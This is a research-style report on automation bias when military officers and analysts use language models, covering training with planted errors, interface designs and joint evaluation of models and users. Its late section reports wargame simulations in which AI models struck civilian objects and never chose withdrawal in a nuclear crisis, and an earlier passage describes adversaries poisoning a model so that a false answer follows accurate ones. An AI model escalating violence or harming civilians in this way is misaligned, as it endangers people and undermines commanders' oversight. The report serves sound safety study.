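The exact percentages probably do not hold for newer models, which make fewer mistakes. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 (the model in Jones and colleagues' first experiment) and Llama-4 Scout are all old by the standards of late 2026. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models, the models were often right on all but the hardest questions. But the experiments also measured how people respond to wrong advice, which a better model does not necessarily improve. Errors that are rarer and better argued may be harder to catch. Errors were common in the experiments, and half of the cases in Qazi's flawed group contained one. A military user might see one only after weeks of good answers.

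Expertise seems to protect people only partly from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The study did not involve a language model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. Advice from a model, whether good or bad, may therefore affect junior analysts more than experienced ones.

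The results on feedback are the most worrying for intelligence work. An air-defence crew often learns within minutes what it fired at, but an analyst assessing a ship's cargo or a general's intentions may never find out whether the model was right. The analyst's situation resembles the condition without feedback, in which people trusted a model that was always wrong as much as one that was always right.

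An enemy could tamper with a military model or its sources, a danger that doctors rarely face, and would have good reason to leave most answers accurate. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 24 participants heard four correct answers from the model and then a false one, on a question they had felt unsure about. The false answer persuaded 96 per cent of them, though the group was small and people that unsure change their minds easily. Participants who noticed that the model was often wrong also could not tell whether it was making mistakes or deceiving them.

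Secrecy could make checking harder. A doctor can open the textbook that CORA cites, but an analyst may not have clearance to read the intercept behind a summary. The citation would then reassure the analyst, who could not check it. None of these experiments tested that situation.

Higher stakes might make officers more careful than volunteers playing for 10 or 20 cents. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some encouragement from real clinics. In its randomised trial, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were apparently not copying its assessments. But that comparison did not test how doctors responded to planted errors.

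Finally, the participants did not have to defend their decisions to a superior. An officer may have to justify rejecting a model's recommendation but not accepting it. As in the ship incident, the person who acts on a report may also not know that a model influenced it. A commander who reads a confident identification cannot tell that the analyst would have written "unknown" without the model's answer.

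## Training and qualification of users

The doctors in Pakistan who followed a language model's wrong advice had just taken a 20-hour course on AI. Parasuraman and Manzey had already concluded, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But training ranges from lectures on how language models work to exercises with hidden errors, and the evidence is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

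| Training | What it should change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of AI | Users expect fluent answers to be wrong sometimes | Weak, because warnings alone often fail |
| Knowledge of one system's failure modes | Users know where to look for errors | Mostly from accidents |
| Practice with planted failures | Users actually check | Laboratory experiments, for the kind of failure practised |
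| Practice without the aid | Users can recognise a wrong answer | Indirect |

### Lectures and known faults

A general course can teach users about the common faults of language models, such as invented facts, but knowing about these faults does not make users check for them. Students in Skitka's study followed a faulty aid even after she had warned them about it. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but their background in AI did not predict which cadets would resist it.

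Knowing a particular system's faults helps users because it gives them a specific reason to hesitate. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had never learned that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Users of language models cannot be taught the faults until somebody finds them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes no failure rates for military tasks, and an Anthropic official told its reporter that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also had no way of knowing how the military was using the model.

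### Practice with planted failures

The best evidence comes from experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, in which engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew which ones they had checked.

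Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared two groups, with 23 students in all. Everyone heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For one group, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other, it raised no alarm on two of the ten, and the students received feedback on how many faults they had detected. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and gave one wrong diagnosis:

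| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly reduced errors of omission at the first missed alarm but did not reduce errors of commission. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found a similar pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Experiencing a failure in training seems to make users more careful only about the function that failed. An analyst who has practised spotting invented facts may therefore be no better at noticing what a summary left out, so a course would have to include practice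 in both.

By the second missed alarm, the students who had received only a warning were doing almost as well as the others, apparently because they had learned from the first. An air-defence crew should not have to learn this way, because a single missed alarm could be fatal.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment on errors of commission with 88 students. Half of them received one wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. Practice that includes wrong advice can therefore reduce errors of commission too. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion still holds in the strict sense that training does not prevent automation bias altogether.

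It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. When the final wrong diagnosis came after five correct ones, no students with earlier experience of failure followed it, compared with six students without that experience. When it came after 20 correct ones, two students with the experience and three without it followed it. Each group had only 22 students, so the narrower gap may be due to chance, but the lesson may also have been fading within two hours.

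Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An instructor who records only whether an analyst opened a source would miss this.

### Practice without the aid

Practice without the aid should slow the loss of the skills people need to check a machine's work. An analyst, for example, might write an assessment from raw reports once a month without the language model.

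The Berlin experiments offer weak evidence that such practice helps. All 88 students in the later study first had to pass a 45-minute test without the aid, and even those who had never seen it fail followed its wrong diagnosis only 20 per cent of the time. In the earlier study, which set no such test, the figure was 74 per cent. But those students had also spent a four-hour session practising by hand, and the two studies differed in other ways. A fair test would give unaided practice to a randomly chosen half of a group.

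### The Navy's programme after the Vincennes

The US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme is the largest attempt to train military teams for this kind of judgment. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the programme to two opposite mistakes. The USS Vincennes fired on an airliner, while the captain of the USS Stark had held fire against an aircraft that then attacked his ship. Teaching officers to be either more or less hesitant would have made one of these mistakes more likely.

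In early simulator tests, experienced teams made the same kinds of errors as the crew of the Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the teams mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

One part of the training taught officers to question their own conclusions. In the "crystal ball" exercise, an instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown that the officer's conclusion is wrong, and the officer has to explain the same evidence another way. The instructor then rejects that explanation too, and the process repeats. Each explanation exposes an assumption that the officer may be able to check.

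In an experiment at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, 40 officers had 90 minutes of this training while 20 others attended a lecture and discussion on different subjects. The trained officers then found 52 per cent more evidence against a given assessment. In one of two test scenarios, 77 per cent of them agreed with an expert's reading of the aircraft, compared with 43 per cent of the others. In the other scenario, training made no difference. The expert had designed the scenarios, so agreement with him is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tested similar training with Army officers and found that it did not reduce their confidence in their assessments, a common worry about teaching doubt.

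Another part concerned teamwork. After an exercise, instructors usually go through events in order and tell the team what went wrong. TADMUS researchers instead had the team find its own examples of good and bad teamwork, under headings such as information exchange and backing each other up. *Guided team self-correction* (2008), a study of 13 Navy teams, found better teamwork and outcomes with this method than with the usual debriefing. Such practice might have helped on the Gettysburg, where investigators found too little "forceful backup".

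The programme also built a prototype display. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a feature the engineer Matt Jaffe had wanted for Aegis. A graph replayed the track's height and range over time, and a panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, with the assumptions it required. Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version with eight expert teams, each of which ran two scenarios with the display and two without. Teams identified more of the critical contacts early when they had the display, and were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They also spent less time passing basic data by voice.

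The researchers could not tell which features helped. Officers thought the evidence panel would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the researchers did not measure this. In the experiment on questioning conclusions, nearly every track was labelled "unknown". TADMUS is therefore good evidence that officers can learn to handle ambiguous data, but weaker evidence that they can learn to resist a confident wrong answer from a machine.

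### An exercise for an intelligence cell

An exercise for analysts who use a language model could combine the Berlin and Navy methods. Suppose a team of four analysts has 30 fictional reports about an enemy brigade near a border and must tell a commander what the brigade is doing. The analysts first write a short assessment from ten of the reports without the model, so that instructors have a record of the team's own view. They then get the other 20 reports and the model. Instructors script the model's main answers in advance, because a live model might make different mistakes for each team.

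| What instructors plant | What a good team does |
|---|---|
| **Two invented facts.** The model's summary mentions a bridging unit and a date for the crossing, and cites report 14, which contains neither. | Opens report 14, removes both claims and checks the other citations |
| **A stale source.** A 2019 record lists a building as an ammunition store, but report 22 says it is now a clinic. | Notices the date, uses the newer report and tells whoever maintains the record |
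| **A leading question.** The commander asks which units will lead the attack. | Asks what would distinguish an attack from an exercise, and tells the commander that the question assumes an attack |
| **A correct surprise.** The model points out that fuel trucks are moving away from the border, as two reports confirm. | Checks the claim and keeps it |

Unless an exercise includes a surprising output that is correct, a team could score well by rejecting everything the model produced. Some sessions should also contain no errors, or analysts will learn to look for mistakes only during exercises.

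Instructors would score each item separately, as the Navy's raters did in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999). Those raters recorded whether and when team members took each action that an event required. Instructors would record whether anyone opened the source, whether that person could say what it contained, and whether the error reached the final report. They would also compare the final report with the first assessment to see when the model improved the team's view and when it made that view worse. Johnston and colleagues had trouble getting raters to agree, so the criteria need to be in writing. In the debriefing, an instructor could use the crystal ball technique, telling the team that no attack is coming and asking why else the brigade would be moving fuel.

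A single session is enough to teach analysts but not to certify them. Suppose a careless analyst catches half of all planted errors and a careful one catches 90 per cent. If a test has three errors and analysts must catch them all, the careless analyst passes 12.5 per cent of the time and the careful one fails about 27 per cent of the time. With ten errors and a pass mark of eight, those rates fall to about 5 and 7 per cent.

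### When the model changes

An update can make a user's qualification out of date, even if the user has forgotten nothing, by changing which mistakes the model makes. Suppose that in every 100 answers the old model invents four sources and misreads one date, while the new one invents one source and misreads three dates. The new model makes four errors instead of five, but users who learned to check every source and not the dates will miss three errors instead of one.

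In the Air University paper *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) proposes treating language models as junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the model inside a system can be replaced suddenly, and what users have learned about the old model's weaknesses may not apply to the new one. Users of Maven had to adjust to a similar change when the military began replacing Claude.

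Cars offer a precedent. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. In a study for CSET, Kahn and colleagues note that drivers got an optional text summary but no training or certification. They also cite research in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. An analyst who moves between models on one portal could easily do the same.

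Retraining everyone after every model update would be impractical. Users' general knowledge of AI and their skill at working without it carry over from one model to the next, so a unit could run a fixed set of test questions on each updated model and retrain users only on the model errors that had changed. To do this, the unit would need the supplier to tell it when the model changes.

### What governments ask for

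The main international text on training is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement from 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to a West Point study by Kahn and colleagues. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It sets no standard for how much training is enough. It also appears to leave out people who receive a machine's output without knowing its source, such as the commanders who read the report on the Chinese ship.

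Government experts negotiating at the United Nations on autonomous weapons went further in a draft of May 2025, which would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". These measures could include design and testing as well as training. The text was provisional, and Kahn and colleagues still described it that way in May 2026. Because the talks concern weapons, they probably would not cover a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports.

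The US military has no finished baseline for training its own AI users. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* on 7 December that a defence intelligence training board was still working on "very basic" requirements. The Pentagon's chatbot portal had been open for a year by then.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* that AI is becoming a mandatory part of training for the Pentagon's cybersecurity workforce, which has about 240,000 posts. The official in charge also described hiring tests in which candidates use AI to finish within a strict time limit. Such a test rewards speed, and it reveals little about whether candidates check the AI's answers unless some of those answers are wrong.

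In March, Washington Technology found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users' judgment sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be why. The new requirements came later, so the finding may be partly out of date, but staffing gives some reason to doubt that much has changed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

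### Training when there is no time to check

One could object that training does not help when people have no time to use it. Rote drills had poorly prepared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but better training would not have given them the missing IFF codes or more than a minute to decide. If the people reviewing targets in Iran had only minutes for each one, better training would not have given them time to compare satellite images either.

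More thorough checking does not always take longer. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, those who had experienced an early failure checked 97 per cent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and took no measurably longer. The difference is small, but it suggests that practice can make checking more efficient.

Training can also help officers do some of their thinking before a crisis. Navy researchers found that inexperienced officers assumed they had to decide as soon as an aircraft came within its weapons' range, while experienced officers considered how close that enemy had come before firing in the past and often found they had more time. In the experiment at the Surface Warfare Officers School, trained officers were twice as likely as the others to set conditions in advance for opening fire, although only 13 per cent of them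 did so at each pause in the scenario.

Training individuals will not fix the time pressure that commanders create by asking for more targets or reports than their staff can check, and it could give superiors an excuse to blame an analyst who had passed the course. But training exercises can show commanders how a deadline affects the number of errors their staff catch. If a trained team catches eight of ten planted errors in an hour and three in 15 minutes, a commander who sets the shorter deadline does so knowing that more errors will get through.

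## Interface design

Training depends on people remembering to check at the right moment. Designers can instead put a reminder on the screen at every decision. They can record the person's own judgment before the advice appears, show how uncertain the model is, link each claim to a dated source, present the case against the recommendation, or require a check before approval. Researchers have tested versions of all five, mostly on paid online participants. The measures that led people to reject more bad advice often slowed them down or led them to reject good advice too.

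### Answering before the advice appears

Someone who answers before seeing advice has at least looked at the evidence, and will notice if the advice differs from their answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" and found no clear difference between them.

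| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, from 8 to 27 per cent, but overall accuracy rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the gain on those should have added almost five points to the total. This implies that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, probably because people also rejected some good advice. The estimate is rough, since the overall difference was too small to be statistically significant. People tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

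A later experiment shows that answering first is not enough on hard questions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in four forms. On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice responded like this:

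| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

With plain advice, participants switched to a wrong answer 56 per cent of the time, just after committing to a different one. Only 36 per cent of first answers were right, so many participants had little reason to defend theirs. Trained analysts might switch less often.

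The main drawback of having analysts reach a full judgment before they see the model's recommendation is the time it takes, because they have to read the reports that the model was meant to condense. That is reasonable for a building that has been on a target list for months, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide could not do it. A faster version would have the analyst look at the two newest sources and record "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell" before seeing the recommendation.

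### Uncertainty in words and colours

A warning that an answer is doubtful should prompt the user to check it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the wording of such warnings on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. When some of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

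The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The gain came from general caution, which helps when half the answers are wrong but may not otherwise. Suppose hedging leads people to reject an extra 10 per cent of all wrong answers and an extra 4 per cent of all right ones. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions then rises by three percentage points if the system is right half the time, but falls by 2.6 points if it is right 90 per cent of the time.

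Colour has produced similar problems. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, including comparison groups. Some results had low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and others also had high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust in the answer. People also spent less time on highlighted results than on plain ones, when a designer would want them to spend more. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they did not test green highlighting alone.

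In the logic experiment, highlighting helped people reject wrong advice. It may also have made them follow right advice less often, although the fall from 66 to 52 per cent could be due to chance. The interface highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability simply because a true statement could be phrased in two ways, so the highlighting is a poor guide to factual errors.

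### Confidence that matches accuracy

A percentage looks more exact than a hedge, but it helps only if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose three models each assess 100 buildings, and each gets 81 right. An officer accepts any assessment with a stated confidence of at least 90 per cent:

| Model | Stated confidence | Accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
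| A | 95% on 60 buildings (57 right), 60% on 40 (24 right) | 60 | 3 | 24 |
| B | 95% on all 100 | 100 | 19 | 0 |
| C | 81% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

Model A's confidence figures match its accuracy and separate the safer assessments from the riskier ones. Model B is overconfident, so the officer's threshold filters out nothing. Model C is perfectly calibrated because its confidence figure equals its accuracy, but the figure doesn't help the officer decide which buildings to check. A useful confidence figure must be accurate on average and differ between good and bad answers.

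Asking a language model how sure it is may produce something like Model B. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, however good or bad their explanations were. It also cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is more severe, which is when a commander would most need them. Newer models may do better, but a headquarters would have to test the one it uses. Steyvers and colleagues tested matching the wording to a model's internal probabilities, which does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

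Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learns to recognise flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston but may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. A figure of 90 per cent from tests in one region is only a guess in another.

### Links to dated sources

Links let users check a claim instead of judging it by how convincing it sounds. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

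| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers in the top row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but added about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 when it was wrong. Most of this benefit disappeared when an explanation accompanied the links.

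Whether designers should remove explanations depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a model were right 90 per cent of the time and people behaved as they did here, adding explanations to the links would lead them to accept about six more right answers in every 100, and about one more wrong one. Leaving explanations out would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A decision to strike an occupied building easily meets that condition, but a forecast of fuel needs probably does not.

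People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, software that highlighted contradictions would give users a specific reason to doubt an answer.

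Many people ignore links to sources. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, though those who opened links may simply have been more careful. The links in that experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Li and Aral found that invented or broken references raised trust as much as valid ones. A person or separate software therefore has to confirm that each source exists and supports the claim. The links must also remain when an analyst pastes the text into a report, because readers of the false report on the Chinese ship had no links to check.

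Neither experiment varied the age of the sources, so the argument for showing dates rests on cases such as Minab. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask how a system's data was collected and how often it is updated. A date beside each claim would give them part of this information without their having to ask.

### The case against

A recommendation with only supporting reasons leaves the user to think of the objections. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check factual claims using either search results or a language model's explanations. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. This overreliance fell when the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, but the workers still did not clearly outperform people who read the search results.

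One reason may be that a language model can write a plausible objection to anything, including a correct recommendation. If equally plausible objections appear every time, they don't help officers tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose the objections persuade officers to drop 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, officers would drop three wrong recommendations in every 100, along with four or five right ones. They would also have about twice as much to read.

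An objection is more useful when it cites something that would be unlikely if the recommendation were right, such as a recent photograph of civilians using the targeted building. A language model could fill in an evidence panel like the one on the Navy's TADMUS display, and it should be able to report that it found no evidence against the assessment.

### A check before approval

Some systems make the user answer a question before going on. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. Before judging the work, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

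People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that check. But the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against people who had no check. Doing both checks was no better. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, linked the assumptions check to less accurate judgments than no check. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but the results point in opposite directions, so one may contain a reporting error. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful.

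A much simpler measure, the reminder to verify the advice, was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice on the logic questions. It made no clear difference to the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues also warn that people who see the same reminder for months may learn to ignore it.

A compulsory check can also become automatic. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an officer who ticks "I have reviewed the sources" without looking will approve a sound recommendation 98 times in 100. The habit saves time and is almost never punished, and the log looks the same as a careful officer's. A better check requires the officer to report something that the recommendation does not contain, such as what the newest image shows, and sometimes the right response is to stop. The check also has to be easy. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which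 people relied less on bad advice when verifying it was more worthwhile. A link that opens at the relevant passage makes verification more worthwhile by reducing the effort.

Checks slow work the most when they apply to every recommendation. Spending two minutes on each of 300 recommendations takes ten hours, while checking only the 30 riskiest takes one. Designers could reserve checks for recommendations that rely on old records or conflicting sources, or that lead to actions no one can undo. They would then have to watch for errors in the other 270, which users may assume are safe. In air defence, even one two-minute check may take too long, so the scrutiny has to come earlier, when engineers and commanders set the criteria for labelling a track.

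### One building on two screens

Suppose that in December 2026 a model recommends treating a building as military. The supporting record dates from 2016. Two displays could present the same evidence like this:

| | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Military vehicle depot. Confidence: 94% | Listed as a military vehicle depot in 2016. Present use not established |
| **Record** | Target database, reviewed 2025 | Analyst's entry based on an image from May 2016. Reviews in 2021 and 2025 added no new evidence |
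| **Recent image** | Supports the assessment | November 2026: 12 lorries in the yard, type unknown. Consistent with a depot or a civilian warehouse |
| **Evidence against** | Not shown | An aid agency's 2024 list gives a food warehouse at this address. Exact location not confirmed |
| **Model's reliability** | Not shown | Not tested on records more than five years old |
| **Before approval** | Tick box: "Sources reviewed" | "What evidence since 2024 shows military use?" Attach it or choose "Cannot tell" |

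Most of the information on the poor display is accurate. Someone did review the record in 2025, but the review date hides the age of the only observation that identified the building. The lorries are consistent with a depot, but the officer cannot see that they fit a warehouse equally well. The Vincennes's console had a similar fault, because it showed the correct altitude but not the trend.

The 94 per cent might be well calibrated for a different question, such as whether the model has matched the building to the right record. It does not reflect any change since the record was made. If 3 per cent of such buildings pass into civilian use each year, the chance that a depot from 2016 is still a depot ten years later is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74 per cent. The lorries do not change that figure if they are equally likely at a depot and a warehouse.

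Suppose the aid agency's list includes 60 per cent of the buildings that have become civilian and, through errors, 2 per cent of those that are still military. Finding this building on the list would then lower the chance that it is military to about 9 per cent. The 60 and 2 per cent rates are invented, but with them a single listing is stronger evidence than both later reviews of the 2016 record.

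The better display also has drawbacks. It takes a few minutes to read instead of a few seconds. If a target list held 100 depots with ten-year-old records and no other evidence, an officer who set them all aside would spare 26 civilian buildings but delay action against 74 military ones until someone obtained newer information.

### When to show only the evidence

A display that gives no recommendation is better than one that does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar approach, "evaluative AI", in which users weigh the evidence themselves instead of judging an answer the system has already given.

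Withholding the answer can reduce over-reliance, but people also follow good advice less often. In the bean estimates, Bo and colleagues tested a version of the advice that left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the suggested number themselves. The share who resisted bad advice rose from 15 to 43 per cent, while the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first answer. In the meal experiment, people without AI did best on the questions the AI got wrong and worst overall.

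Showing only the evidence makes most sense when nobody has measured the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked, the user has the skill and time to assess the evidence, and a wrong approval would do far more harm than a delay. The decision about the building meets these conditions, but a decision about an incoming missile meets almost none. Questions about an enemy's next move are also good candidates. Probasco and colleagues point out that no amount of data can remove all the uncertainty from such predictions, and a single recommended answer tends to hide it.

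A model that only selects evidence can still mislead. If it searched only for signs of military use, the officer would be in the same position as the people in the number puzzle, who saw mostly examples that fitted their first guess. The officer should be able to see what the model searched for and run other searches, including one for signs that the building is civilian.

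## Evaluating the model and its users together

Most of the interface experiments used paid volunteers, so an armed force still has to find out how its own officers respond to its own software. Most published tests of language models in military decisions leave officers out, and researchers instead put a model in charge of a simulated country and record what it does. Such tests can reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone relies on the model, but measuring automation bias requires a test that includes users.

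### Models in simulated conflicts

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played the countries involved and chose their actions turn by turn. Two of the study's four measures record how often a model attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military functions. The other two use a simulated casualty score, adapted from military doctrine, to record the average and the highest harm to civilians that a model tolerated.

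All three models attacked civilian objects in the simulations, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a test using single questions would have missed.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The nearly fourfold gap between Llama and Gemini supports this, but all three models are old by late-2026 standards. Drinkall also does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The dual-use measure is harder to interpret than the civilian one, because attacking a power station that supplies a base can be lawful. If the 90 runs were split evenly, each model had only ten in each region, which is too few to conclude much about regional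 differences.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a nuclear crisis simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five older models in charge of fictional countries, and all five also escalated to some degree.

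None of this shows that the models are more aggressive than people. Officers, too, take risks in a war game that they would avoid in a war, so a fair comparison would put them through the same scenarios. *AI Arms and Influence* itself requires that such simulations be calibrated against human reasoning before they are used. Playing a leader also differs from advising one, so a model that never withdraws when it plays a president might still list withdrawal when a planner asks for options.

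### The same advice for many staffs

A small bias in a model's advice matters more when many headquarters use the same model. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to draft operation plans and wargame courses of action. The Pentagon planned to start with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe and later extend the project to all the combatant commands.

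Suppose ten staffs are deciding how to respond to a border incident, and the right response is to wait. If each staff's human planners wrongly recommend a strike 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other staffs, the chance that six or more staffs recommend one is about 0.6 per cent. If all ten staffs instead adopt the advice of one model with the same error rate, two are still wrong on average, but all ten are wrong in one incident out of five. A commander who consulted several of them would take their agreement as confirmation, as the Patriot command centre did with its two batteries.

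Real staffs would word their questions differently and get somewhat different answers, so they would not all make exactly the same errors. Buying models from several companies could also help, but only if the models have different biases. They may not, since the three models that never withdrew in the nuclear simulation came from three different companies.

Neither simulation included an officer who could reject the advice, and officers' responses can change which of two models is safer. Suppose one model gives ten wrong recommendations in 100, but most are obvious and officers catch nine. A second model gives only four, but they are subtle and officers catch two. The second model would look safer if tested alone, yet two of its errors would reach the commander, compared with one from the first.

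### A test of the whole team

A test of the team would have officers decide comparable cases under three conditions:

| Condition | What the officers receive | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The source reports only | How accurate officers are without the model |
| Model as it is | The reports and the model's real advice | Whether the model helps, and how much good advice officers reject |
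| Planted errors | The reports and advice that testers have partly falsified | How much wrong advice officers accept |

An officer who has already decided a case will remember it, so no officer should see the same case twice. With 60 cases and three groups of officers, each group could decide 20 cases in each condition, and testers would rotate the sets so that every case appears in all three conditions.

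The cases also need known answers, which is feasible for questions such as whether a building is in military use or what a set of reports contains. It is harder for plans because, as Drinkall points out, strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer. Testers can still plant a factual error in a plan, such as a route over a bridge that one of the reports lists as destroyed, and see whether anyone notices.

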